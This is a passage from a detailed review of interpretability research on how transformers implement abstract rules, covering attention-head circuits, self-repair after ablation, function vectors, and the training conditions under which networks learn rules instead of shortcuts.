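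A rise in the swapped colour's logit is better evidence, but not conclusive on its own. As with patching scores, an edit that erased the places could look like a partial exchange, because the Output Head might then split its attention between red and blue. The random shuffles make this explanation less likely, since they also disrupt the places but did not have the same effect. It is less likely still because the head's attention moved to the other colour instead of splitting between the two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that places determine what the Output Head attends to, but much weaker evidence that researchers can control what the model writes.

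### Several heads for each job

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy. Two other decoder heads function like the Output Head and contribute substantially to the final logits.

This could leave the answer unchanged. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the Output Head adds 3 to the logit of whichever colour it attends to, and each of the other two heads adds 2. Before the swap, all three attend to blue, so blue gets 7 and red gets 0. If the swap makes only the Output Head attend to red, blue gets 4 and red gets 3. The correct colour's logit has fallen and the swapped colour's has risen, as in the experiment, but the model still writes "blue".

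The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tang and colleagues edited the encoder, which all three output heads read from, so if the swapped places reached one head's keys, they might be expected to reach the others' too. Perhaps the other two heads rely more on a different source. The first encoder layer contains a second head that works much like the Question-Broadcast Head. The swap did not change that head, so it would have kept sending out the original places. Tang and colleagues do not report where the other two output heads attended after the swap. Checking this, and then repeating the swap on both encoder heads at once, would show where the model retains the original answer.

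They removed heads one at a time and found that no single removal did much harm to the model's performance. This is compatible with their earlier result that ablating either retrieval head breaks up the place information, because that experiment looked at activations inside the circuit, while this one looked at the final answers, which the model can still reach by other routes. By the usual test, none of the six heads is necessary for the behaviour. The circuit is sufficient, but it is one of several overlapping routes to the answer.

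Tang and colleagues identify at least one partial substitute for every head except the Function-Retrieval Head, one of the six, which supplies the position of S. The model also works without this head, so it must have a way to get the position elsewhere or do without it, but the circuit diagram doesn't include one.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two forms of redundancy: overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes are active at once, and preemption, in which a backup cause takes effect only if the first is removed. The extra output heads are closer to overdetermination because they already contribute in the unedited model, so the swap's partial effect doesn't require any head to respond to the edit. Either form could make the model robust to removing a head. Measuring whether the other heads contribute more after the removal would distinguish the two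 forms.

### Self-repair in language models

When researchers remove part of a circuit from a language model, other parts can compensate, which they call self-repair. Much of the work on this uses a task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model has to finish a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that three attention heads contribute most to writing the correct name. The average gap between the logits of the two names is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

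Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head to any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model. Their own method therefore measures each head twice. If $S$ is the set of main heads and $u$ is a possible backup, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's logits when $u$ is removed from the intact model, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when $u$ is removed after $S$ has gone, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. A high score means that $u$ matters more once the main heads are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.941 at finding the eight known backups. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three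 heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is hurt.

This is close to what Tang and colleagues say they need, which is a systematic way to find every redundant pathway and edit them all at once. But it only finds the pathways, and swapping two places also requires knowing how each pathway represents them.

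It is less clear what the backups do before anything is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair noisy and traced part of it to a rescaling step near the output, which can amplify whatever is left when a removal shrinks the residual stream. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that most of the apparent reaction was already present before the removal. On their account, some components constantly counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, so the output falls by less than expected.

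To test this, they varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the signal in those neurons to a strength $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the value for the opposite verdict. For a later component $r$, they fitted

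$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the component's contribution to the verdict, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise. A component that always pushes back should follow a straight line with a negative slope.

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven had negative slopes.

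The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gong and colleagues' score rises whenever a head's effect grows after a removal, whether the head was previously inactive or had the opposite effect. The difference still matters in practice, since researchers can estimate the compensation before they edit anything if it is a fixed response. Ahmad and colleagues found that the model's weights alone gave a fair indication of how strong each response would be. Their main evidence comes from one kind of question and one position in the answer, so it is too early to apply this finding to a model that writes a sequence of colours.

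Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models compensated less for removed heads on the name task. They compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. In the model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored slightly more than the full 0.5. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing at the output.

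The larger model still has backups. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from adjusting, the damage in the 12-billion-weight model grew by about 0.30 logits. Covering 90% of the helpful response took 34 heads in that model, compared with one in the one-billion-weight model. They suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include changes that partly cancel each other, but they have not tested this. When someone edits a circuit, a large model may undo less of the edit, but the parts that undo it are harder to find.

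### Moving the function letter

The circuit is also limited by letter order. When Tang and colleagues moved the function letter to the front, changing A S B to S A B, performance fell to chance. They conclude that the model always treats the second letter as the function.

This is because the function letter was always second in the training data. One-argument functions were written after their argument, and two-argument functions were written between their arguments. Nothing in training required the model to distinguish "the letter that names a function" from "the letter in second place". Similarly, a person who has only seen sums written as 2 + 3 might not understand + 2 3, even though they know how to add.

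Whether the failure counts against calling the mechanism a rule depends on whether it is systematic or erratic. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, describe systematic errors as those that come from applying a wrong assumption consistently, and erratic errors as those that follow no pattern. They consider erratic errors much more serious. A model that consistently treats the second letter as the function is following a rule based on a wrong assumption.

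The circuit allows a more specific prediction for S A B, where S is first, A is second and B is third. If the model still finds the definition of S and uses the letters in the order third, first, third, it should write "blue" at the start and the end. In the middle, it would look up the colour of the first letter, S, which has none. If it instead treats A as the function, it will look for a definition that doesn't exist. Accuracy at chance is consistent with either possibility, and with a general breakdown. The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations, but Tang and colleagues do not report them.

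The larger model in Lake and Baroni's 2023 study poses a sharper challenge. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any rules that produced exactly four colours, it could not reliably apply such rules, although its training included rules that produced fewer and more colours. A narrow scope doesn't explain that failure, because four is in the middle of the range. The equivalent test for Tang and colleagues' model would be to leave one ordering, such as third, first, third, out of the training data. The circuit they describe should pass, since it handles each colour's tag separately. Their model was almost certainly trained on every possible ordering many times, so its 94% doesn't show whether it would pass this test.

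The evidence so far seems to support a rule with a narrow scope. The same heads handle whatever letters and colours the prompt supplies, and the swap shows that the items' positions guide the choice. But the rule only rearranges items in a fixed format, which is far from a general ability to apply functions.

Different training can widen the scope, as in Tang and colleagues' second model, whose functions take up to five arguments. They report tracing the circuit in this model but not repeating the swap, so the evidence from editing still comes from a single network. The swap would be worth trying in the second model because its encoder has 12 heads instead of 16, which may leave fewer spare heads to preserve the original answer. Editing the head that combines the Primitive-Pairing and Primitive-Retrieval jobs would need care, because it feeds both the keys and the queries of the Output Head,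 and an edit there could change both sides of the comparison.

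## Do large language models use similar circuits to follow abstract rules?

Tang and colleagues could trace their circuit because the network was tiny and did only one task. Their preprint leaves open whether larger models contain anything similar. Large language models learn from ordinary text rather than thousands of episodes of the same puzzle, so they might well follow rules in some other way. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight Meta model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each.

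Their prompts contain two complete examples and one incomplete one, each on its own line, with carets between the tokens:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The next token should be "ks", because the third token repeats the first in both examples. Yang and colleagues call this rule ABA. Under their other rule, ABB, the third token repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". In the terms used so far, A and B are roles and the tokens are fillers.

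The tokens are random, so the model couldn't have learned from its training text that "ks" tends to follow "ixe". The model gave the right answer 95% of the time, whereas one that ignored the examples and always repeated the first token of the last line would be right about half the time. Psychologists have used the same kind of pattern to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

### One prompt in three stages

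Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads apply the rule. The symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, determine the role of the third token in each example. At the second "iac", such a head forms a query from the token's identity and finds a matching key at the first "iac". An ordinary copying head would then retrieve the token itself, but a symbol abstraction head retrieves the token's position in the example. The second "iac" therefore receives something like "same as the first", which marks it as an A. The second "ptest" gets the same mark. In "ilege iac iac", the match would be in second place, so the mark would be B. The mark doesn't depend on which tokens appear, so the head can handle combinations that never occurred in training.

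The symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the caret after "ixe", where the model predicts the next token. They attend to the third token of each example, which has the role A in both, and output A as the role of the next token.

The retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn this role back into a token. They use A as a query to find "ks" and copy it to the output. This works only if "ks" is already marked as A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a role vector to the residual stream at "ks", as earlier research on language models suggests, but they did not trace this step.

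### Separating a token's role from its identity

Changing the rule in a prompt normally changes the answer as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a head carries the rule or just the answer. Yang and colleagues avoided this with two kinds of paired prompts:

| What differs | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Normal answers | Predicted answer to prompt 1 after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks and ks | ixe |
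| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ks and ixe | ixe |

In the role pair, the rule changes from ABA to ABB, but the last line also changes, so the answer to both prompts is "ks". If a head carries only the answer, its content is the same in both prompts, and copying its activation from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should have no effect. If a head carries the role, it has A in prompt 1 and B in prompt 2, and copying the B into prompt 1 should make the model choose the second token of prompt 1's last line, "ixe". This is a strong test because "ixe" is not the right answer to either prompt, so copying the answer from prompt 2 could not produce it.

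In the token pair, both prompts follow ABA but use different tokens. Patching a head that carries only the role should therefore have no effect, while patching one that carries the token should change the answer to "ixe".

Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a causal mediation score:

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

Here $c$ is prompt 1, $c^*$ is prompt 1 with the patch, $y$ is the normal answer, $y^*$ is the answer the patch should produce, and $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of $y$ on prompt $c$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the normal answer "ks" starts with a logit of 12 and the predicted answer "ixe" with 9, and the patch moves them to 11 and 10. The logit of "ixe" minus that of "ks" rises from −3 to −1, so the score is 2, but the model still answers "ks". A positive score therefore shows only that the patch shifted the logits in the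 predicted direction. The strongest heads in each group scored roughly 0.5 to 1.2, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often a patch changed the answer.

Yang and colleagues found two stages using the role pairs. In the early layers, the effect was mostly at the third token of each example, and in the middle layers it was at the last position. Using the token pairs, they found a later stage, also at the last position. They kept only heads whose scores passed a significance test that limited the risk of even one false positive in the whole model to less than 5%.

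Part of this order is unavoidable, since a head can't move a role to the end of the prompt before the model has determined that role in the examples. But the model could have used the same heads for roles and tokens at the last position, so their separation is a real finding.

### Checking what the heads do

The attention patterns largely matched the proposal. In the abstraction heads, the third token of an example attended to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. In the induction heads, the last position attended to the third tokens of the examples. In the retrieval heads, the last position attended to the first token of the last line under ABA and to the second under ABB. The abstraction and induction patterns were stronger for the second example than for the first.

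Yang and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to find out what the heads write. They compared a head's outputs on many pairs of prompts. If the head writes roles, its outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same, whatever the tokens are. If it writes tokens, they should be similar whenever the token is the same. The correlations with these two predicted patterns were:

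| Heads | Output matches the role pattern | Output matches the token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The queries, keys and values mostly fit as well. The values in the abstraction heads matched the role pattern at 0.67 and the token pattern at 0.17. The keys in these heads fit less well. They should carry token identity, so that the second "iac" can be matched to the first, but they matched the role pattern (0.62) much better than the token pattern (0.22). Yang and colleagues reasonably describe the keys as a mixture, but the evidence for this matching step is weaker than for the rest.

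The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also retained some information about the tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues took this to mean that the model only approximates the three stages. They suggested that this might explain content effects, in which people or language models reason better about some subjects than others even though the logical form is the same. If the representation of a role includes some information about its filler, the subject matter could affect the reasoning.

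The extended version adds evidence that the heads represent the roles less dependently on particular tokens than first appeared. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell A from B in the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both groups of heads, so part of their output represents the role in the same way for all tokens. The link to content effects is still a guess, because random tokens have little or no subject matter and this task therefore can't show whether the leftover token information ever misleads the model.

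To test whether the heads are necessary, Yang and colleagues removed them cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring heads in each group. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three groups. In one control, they swapped each head on the removal list for the lowest-scoring head in the same layer, and in another they removed heads at random. In both controls, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage.

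This is stronger evidence of necessity than Tang and colleagues had, since no single removal did much harm in the small model. Removing whole groups also takes out heads that can compensate for one another. But the result doesn't show that the heads are specific to this rule, because a model without its main copying heads would probably fail at many other tasks. Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient, meaning that patching them changes the answer as predicted while the rest of the model runs normally. They did not test how well these heads perform with everything else ablated, so there is no measure of the circuit's faithfulness.

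The patching experiments were repeated on 12 other models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models did almost perfectly with ten examples and had heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no detectable abstraction heads. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Gemma 2, with two billion weights, is only slightly larger than the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.

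### Induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads are different from ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, although the two do abstractly similar jobs. To compare them, Yang and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. This measure barely correlated with the heads' symbolic induction scores (0.13 in the first version of the paper and 0.11 in the extended one).

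The symbolic induction heads had much more in common with the heads that produce function vectors. Eric Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors in 2024, built them from the average outputs of certain heads on prompts with worked examples. Adding such a vector to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt can make it perform the same task without any examples.

To find the relevant heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to hide the rule. They replace one head's output at the last position with its average on intact prompts, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. These scores correlated with the symbolic induction scores at 0.82 in the first version and 0.86 in the extended one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are essentially the same.

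The two scores agree partly because both come from ABA and ABB prompts and both measure how replacing a head's output at the last position changes the answer. Their high correlation is good evidence that these heads carry the rule in this task, but weaker evidence that the heads that produce function vectors for other tasks, such as translation, also work with abstract roles.

Yang and colleagues also calculated function-vector scores at the third token of each example. These scores correlated with the abstraction-head scores (0.47) but hardly at all with the induction-head scores (0.06). The researchers suggest that the model first forms a function vector for each example, and that the induction heads then combine these vectors at the end of the prompt.

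### What more examples change

Llama 3.1 70B needs only two examples, but smaller models need more. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses this difference to study what the examples contribute. Gemma 2-2B, a Google model with 208 attention heads, answers 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example, 93% with four, and 99% with ten. This improvement might come from new heads taking over as examples are added, or from the same heads sending a stronger signal.

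Wessel ran the same patching tests with one, two, four and ten examples. In Gemma, largely the same heads scored highest each time, and their scores grew. The score of the strongest induction head on ABB rose from 0.9 to 7.4. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were much the same.

The pattern was less consistent in Alibaba's Qwen 3-4B. Only one of its induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, and that head's average score rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten. Wessel suggests that the effect spreads over more heads in this model. That would still be compatible with a single circuit, but "amplification" describes Gemma and Llama better than Qwen.

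To test whether the heads' outputs could change the answer, Wessel then copied them from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with the same last line but only the last of those examples. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB.

In another experiment, the target had no examples, only a line such as "ks ^ ixe ^". No answer is correct without examples, so accuracy is how often the model gives the answer the donor's rule requires. Patching seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. So the model could complete the same line with "ks" or "ixe", depending on where the activations came from. The abstraction heads are not involved in this experiment because the target has no completed examples for them to process.

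The table gives the ABA results for all three models, in percent. In the "different tokens" column, the donor follows the same rule but shares no tokens with the target.

| Model and target | No patch | Abstraction heads | Induction heads | Induction heads, different tokens | Retrieval heads | All groups | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one example | 17 | 20 | 71 | 54 | 67 | 88 | 9 |
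| Llama, one example | 60 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 85 | 95 | 67 |
| Qwen, one example | 27 | 57 | 83 | 56 | 86 | 96 | 30 |
| Gemma, no examples | 1 | – | 31 | 23 | 18 | 56 | <1 |
| Llama, no examples | 3 | – | 36 | 39 | 48 | 72 | 5 |
| Qwen, no examples | 0 | – | 7 | 1 | 16 | 44 | 0 |

The results for random heads show that patching alone doesn't produce the effect, although patching them did raise Llama's accuracy with one example by seven points. The results for retrieval heads are harder to interpret because the donor has the same last line as the target. The donor's retrieval heads may already encode the answer, and patching them may simply copy it into the target. Wessel argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because copying the answer should raise accuracy to the donor's 99%. But it wouldn't necessarily do so, since the unpatched heads and the MLPs can still push the output toward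 the original answer.

Donors with different tokens provide cleaner evidence, because they don't contain the answer. Patching only the induction heads from such a donor raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 54%, so these heads must carry something about the rule itself. Whether the donor shared the target's tokens made almost no difference in Llama. With one example in the target, donors with different tokens produced about 69% of the gain from matching donors in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen, which suggests the heads in these models carry token information as well. This agrees with the token traces in the larger Llama.

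Qwen is the weakest case. Without examples, the different-token patch had almost no effect on ABA, though it raised accuracy on ABB from 3% to 27%. Patching the abstraction heads alone helped a great deal in Llama and Qwen but hardly at all in Gemma, so the evidence for the first stage of the circuit is weakest in Gemma, the model Wessel studied most closely.

Wessel concludes that the circuit is present before the model processes any examples. In one sense this must be true, since examples don't change a model's weights. The more interesting result is that the later layers can act on a rule signal even when nothing in the prompt supports that rule.

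### Replacing the examples with a vector

Wessel tested this without a matching donor by making a function vector for each rule. This involved averaging each head's output over prompts with ten examples, then adding up the averages for the 29 heads in Gemma that had passed the significance test. Adding 25 times the ABA vector at layer 12 of a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. For ABB, accuracy rose from 11% to 89%.

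Wessel then added the vectors again with some of the heads removed:

| Condition | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector can largely replace the induction heads, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token. This is the most direct evidence that one stage of the circuit feeds the next, since Yang and colleagues identified the stages separately and did not trace the paths between them. A control that removed nine unrelated heads would make the evidence stronger, because the drop to 13% could partly come from general damage to the model.

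The drop to 65% for ABA suggests that the vector acts partly through the induction heads. This is possible because the vector enters the network at layer 12, before the strongest induction head, which is in layer 14.

The vector's effect also depends on its size. At its natural size, it raised ABA accuracy to only 2%. Multiplying it by 10 gave 55%, and multiplying it by 100 gave 22%, presumably because such a large addition disrupts the model. Wessel describes examples and function vectors as two sources of input to the same circuit, and the removal results support this. But a vector that needs to be multiplied by 25 is not simply the signal that examples normally produce. Patching the induction heads at their natural strength gave 31% accuracy, which is probably a better guide to how much they contribute on their own.

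### Comparison with the small model's circuit

The two mechanisms end in much the same way. The small model's Output Head finds the colour with the right place tag and copies it, while the language models' retrieval heads find and copy the token with the right role. Both mechanisms keep roles and fillers largely separate until the last step, so they can apply a rule to new tokens.

The two circuits may be even more alike than their names suggest. In every ABA or ABB prompt, A is the first token of the last line and B is the second, so "predict A" and "copy the first token" are the same instruction. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the induction heads write an abstract variable or just a token's place in its line. Yang and colleagues describe the values in the abstraction heads as holding that place, which is very close to the small model's place tags.

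There is also direct evidence that the induction heads attend by a token's place in the line. Yang and colleagues used four-token rules, such as AABA and ABCB, to test whether symbolic induction heads match the previous role, much as ordinary induction heads match the previous token, or match the place in the line. The queries and keys correlated with the place pattern at 0.63 and 0.73, but with the previous-role pattern at only 0.33 and 0.29. The RHS-Scanner Head in the small model similarly goes through the colours of a definition by place.

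The small model and the language models differ most clearly in where they keep the rule. In the small model, linear probes found no representation of the function at any single position, and the ordering stays spread over several tags. In the language models, the outputs of the induction heads at the last position identify the rule, and researchers can move those outputs to another prompt.

The difference between the tasks may explain part of this contrast. ABA and ABB determine a single token, so one tag, "first" or "second", is the complete rule. The function S determines three colours, and the small model handles them one at a time. The tag "3rd" at the start marker is enough to determine the first colour. If S produced only one colour, that tag would fully describe S, and a probe at the start marker might well find it. Testing language models on rules that produce several tokens would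 show whether they also keep longer rules in one place or read them off step by step.

Models can learn different mechanisms for the same task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. These models formed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They applied the rule through a rotation in the residual stream that moves the correct token into the part of the stream that determines the output. Finding abstraction heads in a model is therefore not enough to know how it applies the rule.

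### From copying to reasoning

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models depends on structured, abstract mechanisms and not just on statistical approximation. In their main experiment, a model chooses between two tokens in the prompt according to one of two rules. To choose correctly, it only has to pass on one bit of information, "first" or "second". It doesn't have to transform a token, combine rules or carry a result from one step to the next. There is good evidence that the models make this choice by the tokens' roles, but the task leaves out most of what people mean by reasoning.

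The extended version of the paper adds two harder tasks. In letter-string analogies, the model has to continue a pattern such as "i j k" becoming "i j l", where the last letter moves forward in the alphabet, or "j k l" becoming "i k l", where the first letter moves back. Llama 3.1 70B solved 99.2% of the forward problems and 82.0% of the backward ones. In verbal analogies, the model has to give a synonym or an antonym, as in "rich : poor". It ranked the right word above the one for the opposite relation in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems.

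Yang and colleagues found abstraction, induction and retrieval heads in both tasks, again in early, middle and later layers. But they defined each type by the position they patched and the kind of prompt pair they used, so any head that had an effect in a test got the corresponding name. The heads were often different. The induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. The retrieval scores for verbal analogies had almost no correlation with those for ABA and ABB. At most, the model uses similar steps in each task with partly different components.

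Letter strings also differ from ABA and ABB because the changed letter may not be in the line the model is completing. In this task, Yang and colleagues found that the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the model first fetches the original letter and then uses the MLPs to turn it into the next or previous one. This fits what Tang and colleagues expected for functions that copying alone can't handle.

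Wessel found the same three stages on letter strings in Gemma, with the same leading induction and retrieval heads as in ABA and ABB but different abstraction heads. Wessel treats this as evidence from a task without copying, but two of the three letters in every answer are copies. With two examples of the backward rule, Gemma got the unchanged last letter right every time and the changed first letter right only 24% of the time. Copying was the easy part, and neither study traces how the MLPs carry out the change.

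## When does training produce a rule rather than a statistical shortcut?

Llama and Gemma apply ABA and ABB largely by role, but researchers didn't control those models' training data, so they can't tell what produced the mechanism. Li and Webb instead trained many small networks from scratch on a shorter version of the same task, changing one condition at a time. Each prompt has five tokens, one complete example followed by the first two tokens of another, and the network predicts the sixth. The answer is "tov" after "kel mur kel tov bim", where the example follows ABA, and "bim" after "kel mur mur tov bim", where it follows ABB.

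### Measuring the rule with an edit

A shortcut may also score well on new prompts, so Li and Webb edited the activations at the third token, the first point at which the two rules differ. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the residual stream there over 1,000 ABA prompts to get $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$ and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. To change the role from A to B in a new ABA prompt, they applied

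$$z_{t^*,\ell} \leftarrow z_{t^*,\ell} - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

at every layer at once, where $z_{t^*,\ell}$ is the residual stream at the third token. For ABB prompts they exchanged the two averages. Both sets of prompts used the same tokens, so information about particular tokens should cancel out and leave only what distinguishes the rules.

An edit counts as a flip only if the edited network gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. For the prompt "kel mur kel tov bim", the network has flipped if it writes "bim", but not if it still writes "tov" or writes "mur". The flip rate is the share of test prompts that flip, so 380 flips in 400 prompts would be 95%. Tang and colleagues do not give a flip rate for their swap.

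### Four kinds of data diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways, and in each case more diverse data gave more flips.

| What they varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
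| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on only 200 prompts memorised them and did badly on new ones, so their lack of flips is unsurprising. The other comparisons matter more because they include networks that answered new prompts correctly but still almost never flipped.

Memorisation could explain the vocabulary result. With 100 tokens, there are only 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 different examples of ABA or ABB, so networks trained on two million prompts saw each one about 100 times. A network could memorise which rule each example follows and still do well on new prompts, which only combine familiar examples with different final tokens. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million examples, and two million prompts cover at most 1% of them. Li and Webb attribute the low flip rates to a solution based on simple token statistics, but they do not trace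 it, so memorisation is only one possibility.

The comparison between two rules and ten changes the length of the examples as well as the number of rules. The two rules are the three-token patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten are five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC. Either change could have made a shortcut harder to learn.

The second row of the table, which Li and Webb call role-token bias, is the clearest example of a shortcut. Suppose that "kel" and "tov" only fill role A in training, and "mur" and "bim" only fill role B. The network can then learn that "kel" in third place means ABA and "mur" in third place means ABB, without comparing the third token with the first two. This works on every ordinary test prompt but fails on "mur kel mur bim tov". The first three tokens follow ABA, so the answer is "bim", but the shortcut gives "tov".

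Li and Webb ran this test by reversing the roles of all the restricted tokens. With a vocabulary of 100 and full bias, the networks scored near the maximum on ordinary prompts but failed on reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test at every level of bias, presumably because learning the usual role of thousands of separate tokens is harder than comparing three.

Two details complicate the bias result. First, Li and Webb measured the flips on reversed prompts, which the heavily biased networks already get wrong without any edit, so the low flip rate and the failed test are not independent evidence. Second, with no bias and a vocabulary of 100, the flip rate is 98% in their training curves for bias but 5% in their vocabulary comparison, although the conditions should be the same. They don't explain the difference, but they probably took the two readings at different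 points in training.

With small vocabularies, the flip rate depends heavily on how long the network trains. Li and Webb generally measured flips when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, accuracy had little room to improve, but the flip rate eventually rose sharply. These networks seem to have found a shortcut first and replaced it much later.

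A much smaller transformer, with about half a million weights instead of 86 million, didn't learn the shortcut. With 50 tokens, it had a flip rate of 96% when it reached the accuracy threshold. The larger network reached that threshold much sooner, with a flip rate of 0%, and began to flip only after about 6.5 times as many steps. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution.

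The pattern was similar on a second task, in which the network reads a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Full bias reduced the flip rate from 100% to 44%, and a vocabulary of five tokens reduced it to 23%.

### Diverse data can also teach the wrong rule

Diverse training data favours rules over memorised cases, but it does not determine which rule a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the main verb's auxiliary, which is the English rule, or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Doesn't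 my unicorn who sing does move?"

The question examples in training fitted both rules. The training runs differed in a side task, in which the network only had to repeat statements. None of 50 runs learned the English rule when no statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most runs learned it when every statement had one. Every run in both conditions scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

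Qin and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the unfamiliar questions during training. The runs that stabilized ended at either 100% or 0%, so they applied one of the two rules consistently. A network at 0% has learned a general rule, but the wrong one, like the small model that always treated the second letter as the function. When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, some runs kept swinging between high and low accuracy.

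### How much the architecture matters

The separation of queries, keys and values seems well suited to rules, so Li and Webb tested whether a network needs it. They trained three altered transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000. The first had separate MLP weights for every position, the second used the same vector as query, key and value, and the third replaced the usual multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network. The first two reached flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

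They then removed attention. An MLP that received all the token vectors joined end to end reached 100% accuracy in all five runs. It responded to bias and vocabulary size in much the same way as the transformer, but took about 40,000 steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

The MLP result is a little harder to interpret. An MLP of this kind has no separate stream for each token, so Li and Webb added the difference between the averages to the network's entire hidden state. The flips show that the MLP represents the rule in a form that works across many tokens, but Li and Webb leave open where it does so and how it applies the rule. The network has a fixed number of input slots, each with its own weights, so nothing here suggests that it could handle the same rule in a longer prompt.

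The ordinary transformer uses a rotation instead of the large models' induction and retrieval heads. First, three attention heads in an early layer determine whether the example's third token is an A or a B. The last position holds both of the unfinished example's tokens, each in a part of the residual stream reserved for its role. The following layers rotate these parts under only one of the two rules, so the output step reads a different token under each rule.

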